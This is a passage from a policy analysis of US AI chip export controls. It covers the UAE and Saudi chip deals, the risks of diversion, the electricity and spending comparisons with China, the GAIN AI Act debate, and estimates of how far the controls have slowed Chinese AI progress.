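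Supporters of the rule wanted to keep most frontier compute in the United States and allied countries. Critics thought it insulted friendly governments and gave them a reason to buy from Huawei. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 12 May 2025 and announced chip deals that week during the president's tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* observed that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial terms, and perhaps had not settled them.

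The largest deal was with the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest of its kind outside the United States, starting with one gigawatt. Fortune (2025) carried a Bloomberg report that the two sides were discussing 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies building in the UAE would get the rest. If the chips were Nvidia's current Blackwell Ultra, 500,000 would be equivalent to 1.25 million H100s, so the UAE could have imported 25 times its old three-year quota every year.

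In July 2025 Trump extended this approach to other countries with an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The packages that the Commerce Department selects get priority for government loans and guarantees. The aim is for other countries to build on American technology before Chinese companies can sell them an alternative.

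The Gulf licences still came slowly. In October 2025 Washington approved chips for the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had agreed to invest in the United States in return. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42, which got none of these chips, insisted it had "gold-standard" security. A month later the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

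In July 2026 BIS went much further and moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a group of favoured partners that includes South Korea and many European states. It published the terms in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a place on the approved list.

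BIS expected the change to save about 50 licence applications a year. Those applications could cover many chips, since a single licence had covered 35,000 GB300s. The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. Saudi Arabia and Qatar got no such exemption.

### The deals in numbers

A licence for 35,000 GB300s covers the equivalent of roughly 88,000 H100s, because the Blackwell Ultra processor in a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s on the 8-bit measure that Epoch AI uses. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two of these processors, so the figure would double if the Commerce Department was counting modules.

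For comparison, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has about 1.2 million, and Huawei will make about 880,000 in 2026.

| | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 | Compared with Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licence for 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | 7% | 10% |
| First two buildings in Abu Dhabi | 253,000 | 21% | 29% |
| First gigawatt of the campus, projected for January 2028 | 2.0 million | 170% | 230% |

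The last two rows are Epoch AI's estimates for Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that forms the first part of the campus. They imply that the first two buildings need about 100,000 GB300-type processors. The chips allowed under G42's original licence would therefore fill about a third of the space, or two-thirds if the licence counted modules rather than processors. The rest could come from Oracle's licences or from purchases that no longer need a licence.

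Construction and deliveries are well behind the announcements. The UAE's ambassador said the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). The embassy said "more are on the way" (Wccftech, *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the first two buildings were complete. They are not yet in service because G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is still testing the equipment (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

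Aleria, a less famous Abu Dhabi company, may have been the first to deploy Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reported in August that the company's expansion included some of the region's first systems with those chips.

Saudi plans are larger and less certain. Humain wants 600,000 chips, and its licence covers 6 percent of that. It intends to build more than six gigawatts of capacity and is looking for an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain says it is on schedule. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate UAE's single gigawatt at $37.9 billion. At that price, six gigawatts would cost about $227 billion, roughly 90 times the initial sum Humain is seeking.

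### Who owns the computers and who uses them

G42 is paying for the buildings at Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. If so, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser will own a large amount of frontier compute, but an American company will decide how to use most of it from day to day.

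The argument that these deals give away American compute depends partly on who uses the capacity. If OpenAI uses the whole first gigawatt, its models will run in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, and the UAE will collect rent. If G42 keeps a fifth, it will have 400,000 H100-equivalents to train its own models or rent to others. Neither company has published how they will divide the capacity.

Under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If it does, at least half of the capacity added under the agreement will be in the United States. But financing a data centre doesn't secure the chips for it. When Nvidia can't make enough for every buyer, a data centre in Ohio still has to wait if the chips it needs have gone to Abu Dhabi. It is also hard to know which Emirati investments would have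 happened without the agreement.

TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW argues that ownership is attractive because it would turn a temporary licence into a property right. That seems too strong, because even Amazon and Microsoft can import chips into the UAE without a licence only because BIS put them on a list, which it can amend without notice. American ownership would make G42's managers easier to prosecute and its accounts easier to examine, but the data centre would still be within reach of the Emirati police.

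### Whether Huawei would take the market

The main argument for selling is that if American companies don't supply the Gulf, Chinese ones will. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, extends this argument beyond the Gulf, calling the licences a "plug-and-play" framework that could also connect East Africa and South Asia to American AI. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the deals as a chance to align Gulf technology with American goals, despite the risks. The American Security Project, another think tank, argues that the earlier controls ceded influence over the region's AI to China.

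Huawei isn't yet a serious alternative for large data centres. Filling the first two Abu Dhabi buildings to the same capacity would take 29 percent of its AI chip output this year, and filling the first gigawatt would take more than two years' output. Huawei can't meet demand in China, and Beijing is unlikely to leave Chinese labs short of chips to supply a company that provides data centres to OpenAI. If Washington refused a large Gulf order in 2026, most of the chips would go to another Nvidia customer.

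The argument is stronger for small systems and for software. A ministry that wants cameras, a cloud service and a language model needs a few thousand chips at most, and Huawei could spare those for a customer it wanted to impress. Chinese companies did expand in the Gulf when Washington restricted chip sales there in 2023. Early customers also tend to stay, because their staff learn the supplier's tools and their programs depend on them. By the early 2030s Huawei may have enough chips to compete for larger projects, and it would find the Gulf harder to enter if many data centres there already used Nvidia chips.

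But buying American chips doesn't commit a country to American models. In September 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42, which had removed its Huawei equipment the year before, released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5. A flagship Emirati model thus helped to spread a Chinese standard, though running it isn't a security breach, because it sends no chips or data to China. The UAE also develops models without Chinese foundations, such as Falcon, so it isn't dependent on Alibaba.

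Gulf investors are also hedging by investing in French technology. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, point out that MGX recently put more money into a Paris data centre whose main partner is the French AI developer Mistral, and that the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. On this evidence, chip sales haven't made the region loyal to American AI in general, though they make the Gulf a better customer of Nvidia and keep Huawei out of the biggest data centres, which Huawei couldn't have supplied anyway.

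### Whether the chips or their computing power would leak

Critics have good reason to ask about G42's past. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that China used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) adds that the Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List. If the assessment is right, the transfer took place before G42 broke with Huawei, so it is better evidence of how far to trust the company's assurances than of what the company does now.

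Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, told a House committee in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China. There is no public evidence that American chips have leaked from G42's data centres. But the first chips under the new agreement arrived only in May, so G42's record with them is short.

Physical smuggling from the campus looks fairly unlikely, because OpenAI would notice if a tenth of the computers it was using disappeared. Smaller Emirati buyers without a tenant like OpenAI are a greater concern, as are traders who only pass goods through the country. BIS describes the UAE as a logistics hub that illicit buyers may try to use, and keeps an export control officer there.

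Chinese companies can rent computing power in the Gulf more easily than they can import chips. A Chinese company's Emirati subsidiary needs a licence to import them, according to Mondaq, but it could ask a local operator for computing time. The 2025 licences limited such access. When BIS let G42 buy chips without a licence in July, those limits no longer covered its new purchases, as Leber and colleagues warned. The November 2026 rule on remote access should have closed most of this gap, because BIS had never exempted G42 from its rules on how customers use the chips. A data centre can still rent about 220 GB300-class processors to Chinese companies without a licence.

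G42 runs what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Helberg told the House committee that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg regarded the wider framework as a pilot for other countries.

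That would be a better safeguard than a promise or an annual audit, if the system works and G42 can't choose what it shows. But in April the State Department described it as something that G42 and its American partners "are exploring", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). When BIS dropped the licence requirement three months later, Washington gave up its strongest means of insisting on the system, though there was no public sign yet that it was running.

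### What an authoritarian host could do with the compute

The UAE's government might misuse the chips without any help from China. *Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or war.

Limiting the size of data centres would do little to prevent surveillance of ordinary text. By the earlier estimate, reading 10,000 tokens a day from each of a billion people takes about 17,000 H100s. The UAE has roughly 11 million residents, so it would need fewer than 200, which it could have bought under any of the rules described here. Refusing to sell or run the surveillance software would target surveillance more precisely than refusing to sell a gigawatt of chips.

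Size matters more for training. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings could train the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example in about ten days. If the UAE took the campus for itself, it could train very large models there, but it would need people who know how. Leber and colleagues think G42 is short of talent compared with the big American companies. If the UAE also seized OpenAI's weights, it could skip the training.

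### Leverage, attack and what Washington received

A large data centre gives the United States and the host country some leverage over each other, but the host can use its leverage faster. Washington can stop sending chips. The world's stock of AI compute grew from about 20 million H100-equivalents to more than 50 million in 2026, and at that pace a country that gets no new chips loses over 60 percent of its share in a year. That is a serious penalty for a government that wants to export AI services, though the chips it already has would keep working. The host can cut the power in an afternoon, which would hurt any American company that had come to rely on the site.

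For now the UAE has much more to lose. The first two buildings will hold about half a percent of the world's AI compute, and even the full gigawatt would be less than 4 percent of the world total at the end of 2026. The balance would shift if the campus reached its planned five gigawatts, or if a single company put a large part of its capacity there.

Iran could also interrupt the service. Leber and colleagues report that it struck data centres in the Gulf during the 2026 war and has threatened the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. Al Eqtisadiah's sources said that work on the site continued at the height of the war, after the state-backed companies behind it took measures to protect the workers. That is evidence of commitment, but a finished data centre can't be moved to safety the way workers can. American companies will need spare capacity elsewhere for anything important they run in the Gulf,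 which removes part of the saving from cheap land and energy.

Leber and colleagues mainly object that Washington got so little in return for the July rule. They found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on China or Russia. The administration can reply that the UAE had already helped in the war, removed Huawei's equipment and promised to invest. Those contributions are real, but BIS could have recognised them with a larger licence that kept the earlier security conditions, instead of dropping the licence.

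A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, shortly before Trump returned to office, which raises a question about the motive for the chip deal. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee count at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, and they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion, saying Washington wants to export AI chips anyway, and there has been no finding of improper conduct. The October 2025 decision to leave G42 out also fits poorly with a simple purchase of favours. Still, the investment gives the next administration or Congress a reason to reopen the deal, which makes the deal a less secure basis for a 20-year data centre.

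### A checklist for the next deal

Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. An official considering such a request could start with these questions.

- Who owns the chips, and who controls the owner? An American company with its own equipment in a rented building is the safest arrangement. A local company with American shareholders is safer than one without, but the official should check who appoints the directors and who can overrule them.
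- Who will use the computing power? The deal should name the main customers and the share each will get, and cap what the operator may rent to anyone else. A data centre with no confirmed customer deserves more suspicion than one that OpenAI has already filled.
- Who can inspect it, and how much warning do they give? Inspectors should be able to choose servers at random and test them. The right to inspect should be in a contract that survives if BIS later drops the licence requirement.
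- How much compute is it? The official should convert the chips into H100-equivalents and compare them with the world's stock, with what the host could use alone, and with what the American users of the site have elsewhere. A promise of matching investment should name the American sites and the dates.
- What happens if relations sour? The supplier can send chips in batches and hold each one until the last has passed inspection. If a buyer of 100,000 chips gets them in four batches and cheats on the first, it has 25,000 chips and no prospect of more. American companies should be able to erase their model weights from a distance and move their customers to another site within hours.

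## Building at home and paying for restriction

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, but chip for chip, slowing the rival widens the lead more. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 14.6 million H100-equivalents and China could use about 2.8 million, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. Adding 280,000 at home would have raised the ratio to 5.3, while taking the same number away from China would have raised it to 5.8.

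But some of the reasons for wanting a lead depend on what Americans do at home. A chip shortage at a Beijing lab won't make American hospitals patch their software sooner or the armed forces adopt AI faster. Restriction also becomes less effective as Huawei and ChangXin expand, while a new power station runs for decades. For anyone worried about accidents, though, restriction has a clear advantage because it can widen the gap without hurrying American labs.

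Building at home and restricting China's access to technology support each other when chips are scarce, because a chip that China can't buy goes to another customer, often an American one. They conflict when restrictions cost American suppliers money they would have invested, or keep foreign engineers out of the labs that employ them.

### What the companies are spending

Amazon expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the total at up to $828 billion, mostly for data centres and chips.

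Estimates for China are much lower but vary more. Goldman Sachs expects Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu to spend about $100 billion, against more than $750 billion for five American companies (with Oracle in place of SpaceX), according to Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects spending by leading Chinese technology companies to rise from $65 billion in 2025 to between about $140 billion and $165 billion in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin's *穆迪：中国云厂商AI资本支出暴增 仍低于美国同行* (2026).

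Goldman warns that the raw comparison exaggerates the gap, because China builds data centres much more cheaply and the state pays for many of them. Beijing plans to put 2 trillion yuan, about $300 billion, into computing networks between 2026 and 2030. Spread evenly, that would add $60 billion a year and cut the American advantage in Goldman's figures from 7.5:1 to a little under 5:1.

Chinese spending has also picked up. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together invested 105 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in JRJ's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026). Over four quarters, their spending rose only 30 percent, against 76 percent for their American peers, so one strong quarter may not mean much. Still, Goldman's projection of largely stagnant Chinese spending through 2027, which McGuire cited in December 2025, already looks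 wrong. Some of the extra money covers higher prices rather than more computing. Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reports that ByteDance raised its budget while memory prices were climbing.

Money could become a limit in the United States too. In the third quarter, four of the five American companies, all except Microsoft, spent more than their operations brought in. They increasingly need lenders and shareholders to stay confident, which Beijing's own programme does not. In November the consultancy RSM US said the AI boom differed from the telecoms bubble of the 1990s because today's giants pay with their own cash, according to 商傳媒's *超大規模雲端商拚AI基建 2026年資本支出估破6000億美元* (2026), but the third-quarter figures had already made that out of date.

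### Electricity and permits

RSM US says electricity, rather than land, is the main obstacle to new American data centres. Chan cites an International Energy Agency forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts. That would be about 9 percent of American electricity demand and more than double what they used in 2024.

China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and in four years it has built the equivalent of the whole American grid. The United States added roughly 50 gigawatts in 2025. About 80 percent of China's new capacity was solar and wind, and most of America's was solar and batteries. Capacity overstates what both countries gained, because solar panels produce nothing at night and batteries only store power. After adjusting for this, China's additions might supply 120 gigawatts on average, compared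 with 12 for America's.

Those rough figures can be compared with the power each country's chips need. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings will run 253,000 H100-equivalents on 200 megawatts. At that rate, the 33 million H100-equivalents that American chip companies will produce in 2026 need 26 gigawatts. If the United States keeps its usual 72 percent of those chips, it would need about 19 gigawatts, more than the average output of everything it added to its grid in 2025. Even at the lower efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, China's own 1.1 million H100-equivalents need only 2.3 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the country's new supply.

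Electricity limits American AI, while China has more power but too few chips. That advantage in power would matter much more if China could buy all the chips it wanted, so restricting chips without building power stations only postpones the problem. This is probably the best argument for treating restriction and construction as one policy.

Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 in China, or 43 percent as much. Goldman put that figure at 60 percent in mid-2025, and published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. By any of the higher estimates, China's share of data-centre capacity is far above its share of AI compute, though many data centres in both countries handle ordinary work such as storing files.

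An American developer with money and land still has to connect to the grid. Projects wait in a queue for the grid operator to study whether the local lines can carry the load. The developer may then wait for transformers, which are in short supply. Chan recommends simpler permits, more staff to process the queue and more production of electrical equipment.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to open federal land to them. The order can't explain much of what companies have built so far, because a site that broke ground the day he signed it would only now be nearing completion if it took as long as the first Abu Dhabi buildings. The order also does little about grid connection queues or state and local permits, which hold up many projects on private land.

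Local consent for data centres may get harder to win. American electricity prices rose 38 percent between 2020 and July 2025, compared with about 25 percent for prices in general. Data centres used only about 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, so they can't have caused most of the rise in electricity prices, but a gigawatt site can strain a local grid. Requiring its owner to pay for new power lines and generators would make the site more expensive but give neighbours less reason to block it.

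### Chips, memory and people

Data centers need chips as well as power, and American companies depend on the same few foreign chip suppliers as everyone else. Nvidia has tried to secure its share of the supply by ordering early. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

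The main federal attempt to make chips at home is the CHIPS Act of 2022, which included $39 billion in manufacturing grants. TSMC, which was awarded up to $6.6 billion, started volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and completed its first Blackwell wafer there in October 2025. The Act deserves only part of the credit, since TSMC had announced the factory in 2020. That first wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so making it in Arizona offered little protection against a blockade. Memory will take longer, since SK Hynix's planned HBM packaging plant in Indiana isn't due to start production until 2028.

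AI researchers are harder to count than chips. McGuire thinks China already equals or surpasses the United States in research talent. Chan reports that as many as half of the researchers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese. But many of them worked in the United States, and the leading American labs rely heavily on staff born abroad.

Unlike most policies, immigration can speed up one country while slowing the other. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco adds to the American workforce and leaves the Chinese one. Some of these researchers may pass secrets back, which is a reason to guard model weights and vet the people closest to them. But it is a weak reason to turn everyone away, since those who stay in China will work for Chinese labs.

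American policy has often made it harder for foreign researchers to move to the United States. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B visas for people applying from abroad. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers. A leading lab can afford the fee for a researcher it really wants, but a university or small start-up often can't. Researchers born in China or India also wait years for permanent residence, because people born in any one country can generally receive no more than 7 percent of the annual total.

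Chan would also give university researchers far more computing power. The National Science Foundation already offers some through its ACCESS programme, but he describes federal support as fragmented. Universities publish their results, so Chinese labs would benefit too. Chan argues that academics do long-term research that companies have little commercial reason to fund.

### Whether regulation would cost the lead

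Many American companies and officials argue that safety rules would slow American labs while Chinese labs carried on. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing partly that complying with fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back.

China regulates AI, in some respects more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The services must respect "core socialist values", and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leading American labs under these rules, with a fraction of the computing power.

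This is a good answer to the claim that any licensing system would be fatal, but a weaker one to the claim that regulation slows labs down, because nobody knows how close Chinese labs would be to American ones without the rules. The Chinese rules also deal mainly with what a chatbot may tell the public. They require much less testing for dangerous abilities, which could take longer, and Beijing can relax the rules for a favoured company.

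How much regulation would slow the United States in the race depends on the rule. Suppose Washington made the voluntary 30-day review of new models compulsory. Each model would reach the public up to a month later, which matters to customers and to a company racing another American company. But the developer could keep using the model for its own research during the review, so the lead that is supposed to compound would hardly change. A rule that stopped training for six months would affect that lead much more. An official who hears that "regulation" will lose the race should ask which activity the rule delays, and for how long.

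### What the controls have cost Nvidia

Nvidia has lost a large market. When Washington required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use, and it missed another $2.5 billion of sales that quarter. McGuire writes that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed Hopper chips brought in $2.4 billion, or 2 percent of revenue.

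The November rule on rented chips may cost it more. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting part of theirs, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

Nvidia's accounts don't support the argument, made by opponents of the controls, that lost revenue means less research and eventually worse American chips. In the October quarter, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. All its operating expenses, including research, rose 57 percent to $9.2 billion. It returned three times that amount, $28.1 billion, to shareholders, so a lack of cash isn't forcing it to cut research.

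Nvidia would have had roughly $28 billion more revenue that quarter if China still provided 20 percent of the total and its sales elsewhere had stayed the same. The real loss was much smaller, because most of the extra chips would have come out of other customers' orders. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

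The argument is stronger for companies that rely more on China and have fewer customers waiting. The big American toolmakers made around 40 percent of their sales there in 2024. The argument would also get stronger for Nvidia if the boom ended, since a quarter of its revenue would then be hard to replace.

### The New York Fed study

The best evidence on other American suppliers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The study took American companies with Chinese customers that the government had added to the Entity List or two related lists, and compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

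To measure the stock market's reaction, they looked at 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. They estimated how each share normally moved with the market, then measured how far it departed from that pattern around the announcement. On average, the shares fell 2.5 percent more than expected within 20 days. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156.

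The suppliers' finances also worsened over the next three years. Relative to the comparison group, their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, and banks charged them more for loans. They dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps fearing that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next, and did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries. The listed Chinese companies were better able to replace their lost suppliers. They turned to Chinese suppliers and apparently bought more from foreign ones.

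That last result is a problem for the controls, because American companies bore the cost while some of the business went elsewhere. It supports getting allies to adopt the same rules before Washington acts.

The $130 billion is a one-off fall in the companies' market value, covering more than a decade of listings in many industries, not an annual cost of the chip controls. For the results on revenue and jobs, the researchers left out 17 cases in which the first listing wasn't the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This exclusion could make the damage look worse, though they report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

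The study doesn't show that controls weaken American research, either. It doesn't measure research spending, and it found no significant fall in capital investment. It also ends before the shortage of AI chips became acute. In an ordinary year, a supplier that loses a Chinese customer has to find another, but Nvidia in 2026 already has others waiting. In later work, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding more of the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, so ordinary savers bear some of the cost.

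### What a chip sold to China costs an American buyer

Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in 2025 that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. He was speaking of a time of shortage, and whether his claim holds depends on what is in short supply.

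Suppose memory is what limits chip supply. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and a Blackwell Ultra has 288, so the memory in two H200s is enough for about one Blackwell Ultra, which counts as 2.5 H100s. Each H200 sold to China then leaves other buyers with about 1.2 fewer H100-equivalents. If that much computing rents for $3 an hour, an American company that goes without it for a year loses about $26,000 worth of computing, though it keeps the money it would have spent on the chip. If the shortage ends after three months, it loses about $6,600 worth.

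If American data centres are short of electricity instead, the sale does them no harm until they have power. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it couldn't plug in. When both chips and power are plentiful, Nvidia can make another chip, and American buyers might gain a little from its larger scale.

| What American buyers are short of | Cost to them of one H200 sold to China | Cost of 900,000, the January rule's ceiling |
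|---|---|---|
| Memory for chips | 1.2 H100-equivalents | 1.1 million, or 12 days of American companies' 2026 output |
| Electricity | None until they have power | None until they have power |
| Neither | None | None |

Even in the worst case, the loss of twelve days is modest, while the same sale would add 23 percent to the compute China would otherwise have at the end of 2026. The case against selling therefore rests much more on what China would gain than on what Americans would lose.

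The GAIN AI Act tried to turn the shortage argument into law. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted to sell an advanced data-centre chip to a Chinese buyer would first have had to advertise it to American buyers for at least 15 business days and give them preference. It would also have had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one that relied on similar production or supply;
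- it could not foresee the sale creating such a backlog in the next 12 months;
- it was not offering foreign buyers a better price or terms.

BIS would have had to refuse a licence to any company that didn't certify all this. The limits were low enough to cover the H20.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill on 9 October 2025, Mondaq reports. David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, because the administration wanted American chips to spread around the world. Congress left it out of the final law.

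Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers would hesitate to negotiate a deal that an American buyer could take from them at the last minute. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) likens the proposal to a price control. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compares it to the AI Diffusion Rule. That comparison overstates the reach of the Senate text quoted here, which gave Americans priority only over buyers in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, or companies based there. The text would have made exports to other countries easier for approved American companies that kept control of the chips and kept most of their computing power at home.

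The Act's main weakness is that a backlog of orders was the wrong test for restricting sales to China. In a shortage, Nvidia could hardly have certified that it had no backlog, so the Act would have worked as a ban. Once supply caught up, the Act would have done little to prevent the sale of a million chips to China, though they would be just as useful to a Chinese lab. It also counted orders from buyers that lacked the electricity to use the chips. A large American company could have blocked a sale by ordering chips for a building with no power, and the Act would not have redirected those chips to a university or start-up that could have used them at once.

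## Judging what the controls have done

Nvidia's lost sales appear in its accounts. The benefits to the United States are much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how China would have progressed if it had kept buying American chips freely after 2022. The Congressional Research Service records three broad aims for the controls: to keep the American lead in advanced chips and AI, to slow China's progress in both, and to slow its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry. The controls could achieve the first two aims and still fail at the third.

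Even critics mostly accept that the controls have some effect. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026), which is sceptical of the controls, the debate has moved from whether they can contain China to how long they can delay it.

### Where China would be without them

The controls are best judged by comparing China with how it would have done without them. Opponents point out how close Chinese models are to American ones, and supporters point out how few chips China has, but both are comparing China with the United States, so neither fact settles whether the controls have worked.

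A rough calculation shows how a large shortage of compute can produce a small gap in ability. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Epoch AI's estimates that computing resources for AI were growing 4.6-fold a year, and that better methods were tripling what developers could do with them. Together that is 13.8-fold a year. If Chinese labs know the same methods as American ones, their lag is:

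years behind = log(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) / log(13.8)

With a fifth of the compute, China would be about seven months behind, which is also the average gap Epoch measured between 2023 and early 2026. If China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, it would have been about four months behind, so the controls would have added three months. The measured gap varied between four and 14 months, too widely for anyone to see a three-month effect just by looking at it.

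The formula is crude because it uses whole countries' compute, though a single lab's matters more. Its estimate also depends on the pace of progress. If the combined growth were only sevenfold a year, the same shortage would put China ten months behind.

China's shortage of chips may have causes other than the controls, chiefly limited financing. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 percent of the American level. Logan Wright, who co-wrote it, expects financing limits to be "probably more decisive" in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). If he is right, China would have had far less compute than the United States even without controls.

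But a company has little reason to raise money for chips it can't buy, so low spending may be partly an effect of the controls. Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was more than six times what it had been a year earlier. That suggests Tencent had previously spent less because it lacked things to buy rather than money.

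### Stockpiles and leaks

American officials expected the October 2022 rule to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a better chip that it could legally sell. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses to switch off defective parts, and it blew some of them on finished A100s to slow their connections to other chips. The modified chip, the A800, was legal to sell, as was the later H800.

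Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but the government didn't change it until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China that year, though some of those chips were not for AI. The legal chips were so good that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle. Chinese models from 2023 and 2024 are therefore very weak evidence of how China copes with a real shortage.

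Evasion of the controls has since made their effect harder to judge, too. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, and *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes how the company got around both American export rules and Chinese import rules. If that is right, Kimi K3 is good evidence that enforcement failed. It also shows what a Chinese lab can do with American chips, so it is poor evidence that chips don't matter.

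The first serious test of a broad shortage may only just have begun, because Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is running out in 2026 and the rule on rented chips dates from November.

### What Chinese companies report

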